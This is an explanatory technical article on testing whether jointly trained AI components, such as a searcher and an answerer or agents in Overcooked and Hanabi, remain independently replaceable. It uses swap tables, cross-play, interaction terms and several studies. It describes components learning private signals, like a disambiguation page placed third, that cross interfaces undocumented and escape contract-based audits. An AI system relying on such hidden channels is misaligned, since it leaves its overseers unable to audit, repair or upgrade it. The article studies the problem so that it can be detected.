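# Testing whether jointly trained AI components remain independently replaceable

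## Components, interfaces and the meaning of "replaceable"

Many AI systems consist of several parts that pass results to one another. A search tool sends documents to a language model, a vision network sends descriptions to a planner, and a language model sends commands to its harness (the prompts, tools and control logic through which it receives tasks and acts on them). Developers often train such parts together on the result of the whole system, because the system then tends to score better. A good score doesn't show whether each part still does the job its description assigns to it. If it does, an engineer can replace it with another. But the parts may have adapted to each other in undocumented ways, and then changing one damages the rest. Researchers in several branches of machine learning have built tests relevant to this distinction. The tests measure somewhat different things, so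 it helps to define "replaceable" first.

### A searcher and an answerer

The example throughout is an invented system with two components, a searcher and an answerer. The searcher takes a question and returns five passages from an encyclopedia. The answerer, a language model, takes the question and the passages and writes an answer. The only written rule for what passes between them is "return passages ranked by relevance". The developers train both components together and reward only the share of correct answers.

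Suppose that early in training the searcher finds nothing useful for some questions and fills its list with loosely related pages. By chance, third place often goes to a disambiguation page, which lists several people or towns with the same name. The answerer is usually wrong when it copies an answer from these passages, and does somewhat better when it ignores them and relies on what it learned in earlier training. Because training strengthens whatever raises accuracy, the answerer gradually learns to treat a disambiguation page in third place as a cue to ignore the passages. The searcher's training then reinforces the cue too, since putting such a page third when it has found nothing useful leads to more correct answers. The pair now has a private signal that the passages contain no good answer. Both parts are still keeping to the agreement, because five worthless passages can go in any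 order and still count as ranked by relevance.

If the searcher is replaced with one that finds good passages just as often and ranks them properly but lacks the habit, the answerer gets an ordinary-looking list on hopeless questions and copies a wrong answer from it. The answerer also fails on some easy questions, because the new searcher may correctly place a disambiguation page third, below two good passages, and the answerer then ignores all of them.

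A component is a part of an AI system with its own inputs and outputs. An interface is the channel through which one component's output reaches another. It may carry text, as here, or numbers, or hidden activations, which are the internal values a neural network computes on the way to its output. The interface contract states the format, meaning and range of what crosses the interface, and either side may rely on it. Leakage is information that crosses the interface and changes the answers but isn't part of the contract, such as the disambiguation signal.

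### How components come to be trained together

Joint training means updating two or more components based on the whole system's results. It can use gradients, a shared reward or alternating updates.

Gradient training computes how a small change in each internal number of each component would change the final error, then adjusts all of those numbers to reduce it. Retrieval complicates this because nobody has labeled the right passage for each question. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) treats the right passage as a hidden variable. Its method adds a helper retriever that receives both the question and the correct answer, and uses the helper's proposals to sample plausible passages. It then updates the helper, the ordinary retriever and the answering model by gradients.

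Shared reward drops the calculus between components and simply pays each of them for how the system did. Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *CoSearch*, built a system of this type that comes close to the invented one. A fixed retriever fetches 50 candidate passages, a language model acting as ranker picks and orders five of them, and a second language model uses the five to answer or to search again. The ranker's reward depends on the case:

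- If some candidate contains the correct answer but the ranker leaves every such passage out of the top three, it earns only a relevance score.
- If it does place one in the top three, it earns the relevance score plus the score of the final answer.
- If no candidate contains the correct answer, it earns the score of the final answer alone.

The answer-only reward therefore applies to the same kind of question on which the invented searcher developed its signal. Relevance gives no guidance on those questions, and anything in the list that helps this particular answering model earns credit. A private signal could form under these conditions, but this is not evidence that one did. Joint training produced a modest gain. Average F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, reached 0.568, compared with 0.553 for a ranker that Zeng and colleagues had tuned for relevance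 and then frozen.

In alternating training, developers freeze one component while the other learns, then switch. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes a passage selector that learns for one pass through the data while the answering model is frozen. The answering model then learns for one pass on the passages the updated selector picks. Despite the freezing, each component still adapts to the other, only more slowly.

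*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a major advantage of joint training: the retriever learns to support correct final answers, not just to fetch vaguely related documents. That seems right, but it also creates a problem, because the passages that help a particular answerer overlap heavily with the relevant passages but are not identical to them.

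### The idea of a module

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) addresses a version of this problem in software. It lists, among the expected benefits of modular programming, the ability to change one module drastically without having to change others. Its test case is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, rotates each line so that each word comes first in turn, and sorts all the rotations alphabetically. Parnas divided the program into modules in two ways. In the first, each step of the work (read, rotate, sort, print) has its own module, and every module operates directly on shared tables in memory. In the second, each module hides a design decision, such as how the program stores its lines, and other modules can reach the lines only by calling functions.

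Parnas then considered changes that a maintainer might plausibly want. Packing the characters differently in memory requires altering every module of the step-by-step version but only one module of the information-hiding version. Yet he points out that the two programs could be identical once assembled, with the same data and algorithms. Whether an engineer can change a part on its own depends on what the other parts are allowed to rely on, which may not be visible in the running program.

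He also found a mistake in his own better design. He had specified the order in which the rotations would come, although the rest of the program didn't need him to. This ruled out good alternatives, such as a module that produced the rotations already sorted, and he classed it as a design error. "Ranked by relevance" also specifies an order, and order affects language models in ways that no contract covers. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) cites findings that they under-use evidence in the middle of a long input, so a retriever may find the right passage but put it where the model makes little use of it.

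The practice of writing such promises down owes much to Bertrand Meyer. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client provides a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, a precondition states what the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition states what the called routine must deliver. A failed precondition means the bug is in the caller, while a failed postcondition means it is in the routine. Under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, a client need only meet the listed conditions to be entitled to the listed benefits. Meyer also requires that a substitute routine demand no more than the original and deliver no less.

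By that standard, the new searcher in the example is a legitimate substitute, because it requires nothing extra and delivers everything in the contract. The system still gets worse, and the fault lies with the answerer, which depends on something the contract doesn't guarantee. Meyer's contracts are meant to prevent this. *Design by Contract*, Venners's interview with Meyer, quotes him as saying that in any sizable system the quality of the separate elements is not enough, and every interaction needs "an explicit roster of mutual obligation and benefits".

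### Why learned components lack a full contract

Developers choose the data and the score used to train a component, but they don't write its internal rules. Training finds some behavior that scores well on the data. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) say that because learned models lack a specification, they rarely behave like software modules and tend to become entangled, to the point where improving one model can make the whole system worse.

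Even a written interface contract may leave much of a component's behavior unspecified. *OpenRAG* (2025) reports that a retriever tuned end to end with a language model learns a very specific kind of relevance, and that such tuning may make it worse at ordinary document search. Two retrievers could therefore both satisfy a contract that asks for passages "ranked by relevance" and still rank them by different criteria.

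A contract can also become more complete, for example by making "no good answer" an official output. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) lets the answering model respond that the evidence is insufficient. In training, an external check decides whether the evidence suffices. If it does, the answering model earns reward for a correct answer; if it does not, the model earns reward for abstaining. The searcher earns reward only when the evidence suffices and the answering model does not abstain. When the evidence is insufficient, the searcher earns nothing whatever its list looks like, so its own reward does not train it to plant a secret cue there.

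A very narrow interface can have something close to a full contract. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split trained image classifiers into one module per class, so that an engineer could replace a faulty module for the digit 5 with a better one from another network without retraining. Splitting the model did not reduce accuracy in 9 of their 16 models. Each module takes in the whole image and returns a yes or no for a single class. This output leaves far less room for unstated conventions between components than a list of five free-text passages does.

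### A definition

Let a be the searcher, b the answerer, and S(a, b) the score of the system they form, here the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Then a is replaceable by another searcher a′ to tolerance e if

S(a′, b) ≥ S(a, b) − e

Whether a component counts as replaceable depends on the tolerance and the test questions, as a hypothetical example shows. Take 1,000 test questions, 900 with a good passage in the encyclopedia and 100 without. With its own searcher, the answerer gets 630 of the 900 right and, thanks to the signal, 40 of the 100, so S(a, b) is 67 percent. Suppose that with a new searcher of equal quality it still gets 630 of the 900 right, but only 10 of the 100. S(a′, b) is then 64 percent, so the old searcher is replaceable at a tolerance of five points but not at a tolerance of one. If the test set contains only questions that the encyclopedia can answer, as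 many benchmarks try to ensure, there is no loss. On the 100 questions without a good passage, the loss is 30 points.

Real figures behave the same way. Park and colleagues gave their trained answering model the search results of two other trained systems, Search-R1 and DART, and measured exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks. They did this with two underlying language models:

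| Underlying model | Own searcher | Search-R1's results | DART's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 46.8 | 46.6 |

At a tolerance of one point, each replacement passes with Qwen3-8B and neither passes with Qwen2.5-7B. The average also combines drops of different sizes. With Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1's results, accuracy falls by 0.2 points on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and by 2.7 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. These results don't show why accuracy falls. The replacements may simply be weaker, since the original searcher finds adequate evidence more often (58.2 percent of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, against 54.3 for Search-R1 and 53.4 for DART). In these experiments, one model with one set of weights acts as both searcher and answerer. A component here is a role with inputs and outputs, and need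 not be a separate network.

A claim that a component is replaceable is therefore incomplete until it names the tasks, the tolerance, the class of replacements and what may retrain. The class matters more than it may seem. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a searcher that returns random pages will lower any score and proves nothing about the answerer. Within the bounds of competent searchers there are still quite different candidates:

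- A searcher from another training run, with the same code and data but a different random start, may have grown a signal of its own with its own answerer, perhaps in fourth place.
- A searcher from another model family probably shares fewer quirks with the old one.
- An improved version is what most engineers actually want to install. If its developers started from the old searcher, it may carry the old signal along, and a successful swap then says little about the contract.
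- A searcher built from the contract alone, by people who have never examined the old one, puts the contract itself to the test.

A searcher trained to imitate the old one is a special case, since it may copy the old one's habit as well as its skill. Any claim about a class of searchers must specify whether it holds for every member, for most of them or on average. Two or three successful swaps show only that those particular searchers fit.

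### Direct replacement, adapters and retraining

Direct replacement swaps in the new searcher and keeps everything else frozen. This test is called a frozen comparison, and it is the condition in the formula above. It is the strictest version, and the only one that directly tests whether the existing answerer depends on the existing searcher's particular behavior.

Replacement through an adapter allows a small extra piece g between the new searcher and the old answerer. The quantity of interest becomes S(g∘a′, b), where g∘a′ is the searcher's output after g transforms it. Between two neural networks, g is often a single layer of trained weights. In the example, it might be a rule that inserts a disambiguation page in third place whenever the search finds nothing. The new searcher works again with that rule, which locates the problem but also shows that the original contract omitted a requirement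 that g now meets. A working adapter is stronger evidence of replaceability when g can do little by itself, because a large enough g could search the encyclopedia and hide the searcher's failure.

Replacement with retraining lets the remaining components learn again, so the test compares S(a′, b′) with S(a, b), where b′ is the answerer after retraining. If the score recovers, other searchers can fill the searcher's role. Recovery does not show that the old answerer was free of private dependence, since retraining may have removed that dependence. Recovery may be enough for a company that can retrain whenever it changes a part, but for a user who bought the answerer as a finished product and cannot retrain it, only the frozen comparison matters much.

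### What replaceability is not

A component is removable if the system works without it. In *Rethinking the Reranker*, for example, the developers discard the selector after training and feed the answering model directly from an ordinary retriever. This shows that the finished answering model can work without the selector, but it doesn't show whether a different selector could have replaced it during training. The searcher in the invented example is not removable, because the answerer needs passages to read, but a different searcher might still be able to replace it.

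Replaceability also doesn't depend on internal similarity. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, has almost nothing in common internally with a neural retriever, yet *Beyond Top-K* notes that it remains a strong baseline against far heavier neural systems. Either could serve as the searcher for an answerer that relies only on the contract. But two runs of the same training code might produce searchers that are nearly identical internally and differ in what they rank third, which is enough to keep one from replacing the other if the answerer relies on the third result.

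A component can be specialized without being replaceable, though the two are easily confused. The invented searcher, for example, does nothing except search, yet it is still hard to replace. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes evidence that ordinary neural networks can develop groups of neurons with distinct functions, but also a finding that a given sub-network tends not to be reused for similar subtasks or combined with others. It therefore lists specialization, reusability and composability as separate goals.

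A single verdict on whether "the system is modular" would also hide differences between components and between tasks. One component can be replaceable when the other is not. In the example, an engineer cannot change the searcher without loss, but could probably keep it and install a stronger answerer that judges the quality of the passages itself. The reverse can happen if a searcher has learned to leave out background facts that its answerer already has from earlier training. That answerer works well with fuller lists from other searchers, so the searcher is replaceable. But a new answerer without those facts does badly on the old searcher's lists, so the answerer is not replaceable. Replaceability can also depend on the task. *OpenRAG* reports that its tuned retriever carries over to other language models on free-form text tasks, but recommends separate tuning for each model on certain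 other tasks.

### Why it matters

People want to upgrade, audit and repair AI systems part by part, which requires the parts to be separable. If the answerer relies on a signal from the searcher that isn't in the searcher's contract, installing a better searcher can lower accuracy. An auditor who checks the new searcher against its contract will find nothing wrong, and an engineer tracing a bad answer may well blame the new searcher when the cause is the answerer's reliance on the old one. Components can also change without anyone deciding to replace them. *Beyond Top-K* warns that the commercial services behind many systems change over time without clear notice, so an index built with one model version silently degrades with the next. The stakes are larger in Drexler's (2019) proposal, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, to build advanced AI as a collection of separate, task-focused services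 instead of one general-purpose agent. Some services would propose plans, others would criticize them, and developers would test and upgrade each service separately. Drexler took the underlying principles, modularity and abstraction, from software engineering. He wrote that if end-to-end training scaled to very broad systems, the functions of their components might not be identifiable or separable. He still expected distinct components to survive, partly because narrow skills learned in depth transfer better, and he called for further study of how coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behavior. His safety case depends fairly heavily on that expectation, which experiments can check, at least for existing systems.

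### The families of tests

Swap tests exchange components between separate training runs, keep everything else frozen and measure the change in score. Measurements of co-adaptation compare many pairings to distinguish a replacement that is weak in itself from one that fits poorly with the other components. Replacement with retraining trains the remaining components again and measures how much of the lost score returns and how much training that takes. Model stitching joins the first part of one frozen network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. Interface probing examines or alters what crosses the interface, for example by removing the third-ranked passage and checking whether the answers change.

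## Swap tests: exchanging parts between separate training runs

The most convenient replacement for a searcher is the searcher from a second run of the same training. Both come from the same code, data and reward, so there is little reason to expect the second to search worse. If an answerer does worse with it than with its own searcher, the two runs have probably produced different habits. Researchers who train AI agents to act together in games and simulations rely on this comparison because they want agents that can work with partners they did not train with.

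### Building the swap table

The test has four steps:

1. Train the whole system n times and change only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. Freeze every copy and cut it at the same interface, here the list of passages.
3. Join every searcher to every answerer and run each combination on the same test questions.
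4. Enter the scores in an n by n table, with one row per searcher and one column per answerer. The n matched pairs lie on the diagonal, and the n(n − 1) mismatched pairs fill the rest.

With three runs of the invented search system, the percentages of correct answers might look like this:

| | Answerer 1 | Answerer 2 | Answerer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1 | **67** | 64 | 63 |
| Searcher 2 | 64 | **66** | 65 |
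| Searcher 3 | 62 | 66 | **68** |

The matched pairs average 67 percent and the mismatched pairs 64, so swapping lowers the average by three points. Each component carries the same weight in both averages, so its general quality cancels out of the difference. The drop varies by pair. Answerer 1 loses five points with searcher 3, while answerer 2 loses nothing with it, perhaps because runs 2 and 3 happened to develop similar signals.

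Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the searcher and the answerer from run i. The two averages are then

self-play = (1/n) × Σ S(aᵢ, bᵢ), summed over all runs i

cross-play = (1/(n(n − 1))) × Σ S(aᵢ, bⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

The names come from games, where agents often learn by playing with copies of themselves. There S(a, b) is the expected return of the pair,

S(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward the two agents share at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An agent may also play one role well and another badly. For this reason, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, define the cross-play of two runs as the average over both ways of assigning the roles.

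### Why the sample is the number of runs

Six runs give 30 mismatched pairings, but the 30 scores are far from independent. A single unusual run affects ten of them, five through its searcher and five through its answerer.

Suppose that all pairings among five of the runs score 60, and that every pairing involving the sixth scores 30. The cross-play average is 50. Someone who treats the 30 scores as independent will calculate a standard error of about 2.6 points. The delete-one jackknife is a fairer method. It removes one run at a time, together with all of that run's pairings, and recomputes the average. Here the average is 60 without the odd run and 48 without any one of the others. If mᵢ is the average without run i, and m̄ is the mean of these six averages, the standard error is

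√[((n − 1)/n) × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²] = √[(5/6) × (10² + 5 × 2²)] = 10

That error is almost four times the naive one. Only the larger error reflects the fact that a fresh batch of six runs might contain no odd run, or two. Extra test questions don't help much. Chirra and colleagues played 1,024 games per pairing, which makes each cell of the table precise, but they had only six runs per model and used the jackknife for their cross-play errors.

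### Private conventions in a simulated kitchen

Some of the clearest failures come from Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare and deliver dishes. The pair earns 20 points for a correct delivery and loses 20 for a wrong one. In the layout called Demo Cook Simple, only one agent can see which recipe the customer wants, but the other can work it out from the ingredients its partner puts in a shared pot.

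Agents can also solve this problem with an arbitrary convention, a rule that works only because both partners follow it. For example, the informed agent might stand by the left counter to mean one recipe and by the right counter to mean another. The opposite rule would work equally well. Nothing in self-play training favors either rule, so separate runs can settle on different ones. The disambiguation page in third place is the same kind of convention.

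Chirra and colleagues compare several methods on the benchmark. The self-play and Other-Play scores below come from earlier work with ten seeds. The scores for code written by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, come from their own six seeds. Each cell gives the average score with the agent's own partner, then the average with partners from other seeds.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play | Code by GPT-6 Astra |
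|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 198 / 191 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 161 / 155 |

In the first layout, the score for ordinary self-play falls from 172 to 36 when the partner changes. The same agents do well with their own partners, so weak agents can't explain the drop. The cross-play scores also have a standard deviation of 82, so some mismatched pairs did far better than others. In the other two layouts, the average cross-play score is negative, so mismatched pairs would have scored higher on average by delivering nothing.

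Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020 to keep players from learning arbitrary conventions during training. In one example game, two players who can't communicate each choose one of five doors, and they score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 10 on any of the four plain doors and 9 on the red door. A pair trained by self-play will settle on one plain door and score 10 every time, but two players from different runs will agree on a plain door only about a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5. Other-Play randomly relabels the plain doors for one of the players in every training game. Choosing a plain door then scores 2.5 on average, while choosing red scores 9, so players in every run learn to choose red.

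More generally, the method looks for the agents that maximize

E[S(a, φ(b))]

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules and rewards of the game unchanged. In the search system, the developers could shuffle equally relevant passages on their way from the searcher to the answerer. A signal based on third place would then carry no information, and training would have nothing to reinforce.

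Other-Play's weakness is that someone has to list the relabelings in advance. Shuffling would not stop a searcher from signaling through, for example, the number of passages it takes from a single article. Chirra and colleagues also object that Other-Play is hard to apply where the relevant symmetries are unknown. Other-Play's results in the table are accordingly modest. In the first layout, it raises cross-play only from 36 to 47 and lowers self-play by 23 points.

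The code written by GPT-6 Astra is a contrast case because no network, including the language model itself, is trained while the code is being developed. In each run, the model has up to two hours in a fresh workspace to write a program for each role, test the two programs together and revise them. It never tests them with partners from other runs, but it is instructed to prepare for such partners and to avoid private conventions. The finished programs then play without the model.

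When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximize only the score with their own partner, the more capable models scored higher but also showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability therefore doesn't remove private conventions by itself, and may help models find them. A goal that gives no credit for these conventions seems to have helped instead.

### Drivers that can change partners

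Joint training doesn't always produce a gap. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a driving policy that imitates human drivers in one city. They then adapted it to another city through self-play, with every car following the same policy in a simulator built from the new city's map. A car earned reward for reaching its goal and lost reward for hitting something or leaving the road.

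They repeated the adaptation with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings, for three pairs of cities and at 48 saved stages of training in total. The average success rate in cross-play never differed from the self-play rate by more than half a percentage point. For example, cars moved from Boston to Singapore reached 93.9 percent in both conditions at the last saved stage. The published spreads are calculated across pairings, so they understate the uncertainty somewhat, but a large hidden gap is unlikely given so many near-identical averages.

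There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, all five runs began with the same imitation policy, and training penalized them for straying from it. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement between runs to this shared start and penalty. They also trained drivers from scratch without either, and a swap table for those drivers would show how much of the agreement depends on them.

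Second, the cars may have little need to coordinate, and a swap can reveal a private convention only if the task gives the partners a reason to use one. The median test scene in Singapore began with three vehicles, and the median distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbor was 27 meters. After adaptation, 7.7 percent of attempts failed, but only 0.7 percent involved a collision, and most of the other failures were timeouts.

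Another test in the same paper replaced all the surrounding cars with recordings of human drivers, and success fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost conventions, such as an expectation that other cars will give way in return. That may be right, but recorded cars also can't brake or swerve in response to other cars, so even a driver that had learned no such conventions would have more trouble around them.

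### Messages made of hidden states

In the examples so far, agents influence each other through observable actions. Some newer systems of language models pass hidden activations directly, which saves the time spent writing and rereading text. The only obvious requirement for such a message is its size, and nothing specifies what the individual numbers mean.

*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on a system of this type. A sending model reads a problem from the MATH test set of mathematics problems and passes hidden states through a trained interface. The receiving model gets those states and a fixed instruction but never sees the problem, so it depends almost entirely on the message. The receiver solved 12.00 percent of the problems with the original sender, 0.67 percent with a different sender and everything else unchanged, and 0.50 percent with no message.

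The last figure makes the others much easier to interpret, because it shows what the receiver can do alone. If S(∅, b) is the score with the channel switched off, the share of the benefit that survives the swap is

(S(a′, b) − S(∅, b)) / (S(a, b) − S(∅, b)) = (0.67 − 0.50) / (12.00 − 0.50) ≈ 0.015

So 1.5 percent of the gain survives, and even that may be an overestimate, because the difference between 0.67 and 0.50 percent is one additional correct answer in 600 attempts (200 problems with three seeds). When the two models switched positions, accuracy fell from 5.00 to 0.50 percent. Accuracy with no message was zero, so 10 percent of the gain remained. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, both replacements scored zero, while the original pairs had chosen the correct next action 23.63 and 19.41 percent of the time.

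The failure is almost total, but it isn't clear that private habits caused it. The models have only half a billion and one billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and solve few of these problems in any arrangement. More importantly, the new sender comes from a different model family, not from another seed, so it has never learned to produce anything the receiver can read. Even its hidden states have a different length, and Zhu and colleagues had to add a projection to make them fit. Testing whether joint training adds a private code on top of this would require swapping senders between separate runs of the same model. The pilot does establish that matching the size of a message is nowhere near enough to make it readable to the receiver. *LatBridge* goes on to train small adapters for new models, a remedy closely related to model stitching.

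### When only one side has trained

Replacement went much better in a system that selects software tools. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained language models to split a user's request into steps, send each step to a retriever as a query and choose one tool from the results. During training, the retriever was BM25, the word-matching formula described earlier. It has no learned weights, so it could not adapt to the model.

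After training, they replaced BM25 with COLT, a neural retriever that other researchers had trained on the same collection of tools. They did not retrain the language models. The share of requests for which the models chose exactly the right set of tools rose at all three model sizes, from 37.6, 40.3 and 41.5 percent with BM25.

A private signal like the one in the invented example requires a sender that learns to produce it. BM25 was fixed, so only the language model could adapt to the other component. Training rewarded it for queries that made BM25 rank the right tool highly, which could have taught it to favor exact keywords. If this hurt performance with COLT, the better retriever more than made up for it. A higher total score after an upgrade therefore doesn't prove that adapting to the old component was harmless, because the gain from a better component can outweigh the loss from a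 worse fit.

The swap also required one manual adjustment. The system discards tools that score below a cutoff, which was 3 for BM25. COLT's scores are on a different scale, so Zhou and colleagues reset the cutoff to 0.6. The interface therefore included the range of the scores as well as the ranked list of tools. Otherwise, the language model receives ordinary tool descriptions that mean the same thing whichever retriever found them, which probably explains much of the contrast with hidden states.

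### Copies that share a start

Most modern systems start from pretrained weights. In the invented system, the answerer is a language model pretrained on a great deal of text. Three training runs with different seeds will use the examples in different orders, but all three will start with the same answerer. If that model is already slightly less likely to rely on lists with a disambiguation page in third place, all three runs may strengthen that tendency. Their searchers will then learn the same signal, every swap will succeed, and the table will show no gap, even though each answerer depends on a rule that isn't in the contract.

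With hidden activations, a shared start has an even more basic effect. A small image network might have three internal units that respond to fur, wheels and water, in that order. A second network, trained from a different random start, may learn the same features in the order water, fur, wheels. Each works well alone because its later layers were trained on its own order. But if an engineer joins the front of the second network to the back of the first, the water signal arrives where the fur signal should be, and the swap fails even though both networks learned the same features.

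Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied what a shared start preserves. They trained an image classifier briefly, for example for five passes through the data, then split it into two copies that continued separately with different random choices. When they averaged the weights of the two finished copies, the resulting network had almost the same error as either one. This usually fails for networks trained independently from the beginning. The internal activations followed the same pattern. For finished weights θ_A and θ_B and any mixing proportion α between 0 and 1, the activations f at nearly every layer satisfied

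f(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ∝ αf(θ_A) + (1 − α)f(θ_B)

to a close approximation. In words, the activations of the averaged network point in the same direction as the average of the two networks' activations. The two copies did not have identical activations, so they had learned somewhat different things, but they had evidently kept a common layout for them.

This is indirect evidence about swaps, because averaging two whole networks differs from joining the front of one to the back of the other. But it suggests that copies from one early checkpoint would fit together much better than independent ones. The same paper also examines independent networks whose units researchers had reordered to match each other. Reordering doesn't change what a network computes if the connections move with the units. After reordering, averaging can work for these networks too, so some of the apparent incompatibility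 between independent runs is just a difference in the order of their units. For one common type of image classifier, though, this required networks 32 times wider than usual.

Researchers have trained image classifiers so that the feature extractor of one works with the classification head of another, with no further training and no loss of accuracy on the original tasks. Starting the training runs from identical weights is one way to encourage this compatibility. That is useful when one developer makes all the parts in a product line, but it confounds a swap test, because the parts may fit due to their common origin and still fail with parts from elsewhere.

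A shared start can therefore let a dependent system pass, and separate random starts can make a system with hidden-state messages fail for a trivial reason. The second problem is much smaller for text interfaces because words keep their meaning between runs, so independent starts are the better choice there when feasible. For hidden-state interfaces, it is worth running both versions. If branched copies fit and independent ones don't, the next step is to test whether a reordering or a small trained adapter removes the difference.

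### Choosing strict replacements

Runs of one training method can converge on the same convention, so different starting weights are not enough to make a test strict. One example comes from the card game Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must give hints under tight limits. A perfect score is 25. Chirra and colleagues tested two-player agents with four kinds of partner: their own training partners, agents trained from other seeds, bots trained on human games, and a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players.

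| Agent | Own partner | Other seeds | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The agents in the second row trained with an added incentive to keep their choices varied. They lose only 0.05 points when paired with agents from other seeds, so they would have passed almost perfectly if the test had stopped there. With the convention bot, they score 4.41. The bot is a competent player that scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, but it and the agents can't interpret each other's hints. The added randomness seems to have led every run to the same conventions, which are not part of the game's rules.

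The last two rows show the effect of a fuller contract. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote both sets of programs. Once it had the written conventions, its programs' score with the convention bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the bot's score with itself. Their scores fell slightly with the human-trained bots, which may follow other customs. Chirra and colleagues then trained neural agents by self-play, adding an incentive to choose the same moves as these programs. Those agents scored 24.31 with their own partners, 23.98 across seeds and 21.69 with the convention bot. Joint training can evidently produce replaceable players and keep its high scores if the training favors a convention that outsiders can also read.

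Partners from other seeds have the same training and level of skill, so when they fail, as in Overcooked, private conventions are the likely cause, at least if the interface has a fixed meaning. When they succeed, the agents may still share a convention that nobody has noticed. Success with partners from unrelated sources is strong evidence that the interface contract is sufficient, but failure with them could also come from weaker skill, a different format or a legitimate disagreement about something the contract leaves open.

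For the search system, a strict replacement would be a searcher built from the contract alone, on a different pretrained model. It should also pass a separate check that it finds good passages as often as the old one. Searchers from other seeds are still worth including because they take little work to produce and their failures are easier to explain. The developers should also record the answerer's score without any passages. If it answers 60 percent of the questions from memory, a replacement that lowers its score from 67 to 64 percent loses three of the seven percentage points that the original searcher contributed.

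## Measuring co-adaptation: a weak part or a poor fit

A new searcher can lower a system's score because it finds fewer good passages, or because it lacks some behavior that the old answerer relies on. A weak searcher needs more training or a better design, while a poor fit requires a change to the answerer or the interface contract. Engineers can't distinguish the two causes from a single swap, because it measures only the total drop. Swapping searchers between runs of the same training partly avoids this problem, since those searchers should be about equally good. But engineers usually want to install a better, cheaper or newer searcher, whose quality differs from the old one's by an unknown amount.

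Testing both searchers with a second answerer helps distinguish a weak searcher from a poor fit. If the new searcher scores ten points below the old one with either answerer, it is probably just worse. If it scores ten points lower with the old answerer and no lower with the second, its general quality can't explain the difference.

### The interaction term

Take two searchers, a₁ and a₂, and two answerers, b₁ and b₂, and test all four combinations. The interaction term is

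I = S(a₁, b₁) − S(a₁, b₂) − S(a₂, b₁) + S(a₂, b₂)

The same four scores can be grouped as

I = [S(a₁, b₁) − S(a₂, b₁)] − [S(a₁, b₂) − S(a₂, b₂)]

The first bracket is the performance lost by switching from a₁ to a₂ with answerer b₁, and the second is the loss from the same switch with b₂. If a₂ is weaker than a₁ by the same amount with both answerers, the brackets are equal and I is zero. A fixed difference between the answerers also cancels.

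When a₁ trained with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, a positive I means that the matched pairs have a higher total score than the mismatched pairs. For example, the first two runs in the earlier swap table give 67 − 64 − 64 + 66 = 5. Exchanging the names b₁ and b₂ reverses the sign, giving −5.

### A language model and an outdated harness

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, applied this comparison to a language model and its harness. One model carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, and a second model writes the harness program. In one experiment, they trained the two models in long alternating phases. The pair's success rate rose from 83.0 to 90.5 percent after the first stage, then fell to 78.5, 48.5 and 31.5 percent.

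Both components changed between stages, so these figures don't show which one was at fault. Wu, Lan and colleagues therefore tested the harness saved at the 78.5 percent stage with the model from that stage and with the model from the next. They also tested both models without a learned harness, using only the basic program that executes their commands.

| Model | No learned harness | Old harness | Effect of the harness |
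|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5 | 78.5 | −4.0 |
| Later | 48.0 | 31.0 | −17.0 |

Let a₁ and a₂ be the earlier and later models, b₁ the condition without a learned harness, and b₂ the old harness. Then

I = 82.5 − 78.5 − 48.0 + 31.0 = −13.0

With the old harness, the change of model lowers success by 47.5 points, from 78.5 to 31.0. Rearranging the definition of I splits that fall in two:

S(a₁, b₂) − S(a₂, b₂) = [S(a₁, b₁) − S(a₂, b₁)] − I

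47.5 = 34.5 + 13.0

The 34.5 points are the model's own decline, which remains when the harness is removed. The other 13.0 points come from a worse fit between the model and the harness. If the harness had still lowered the score by only four points, the later model would have scored 44.0 percent with it.

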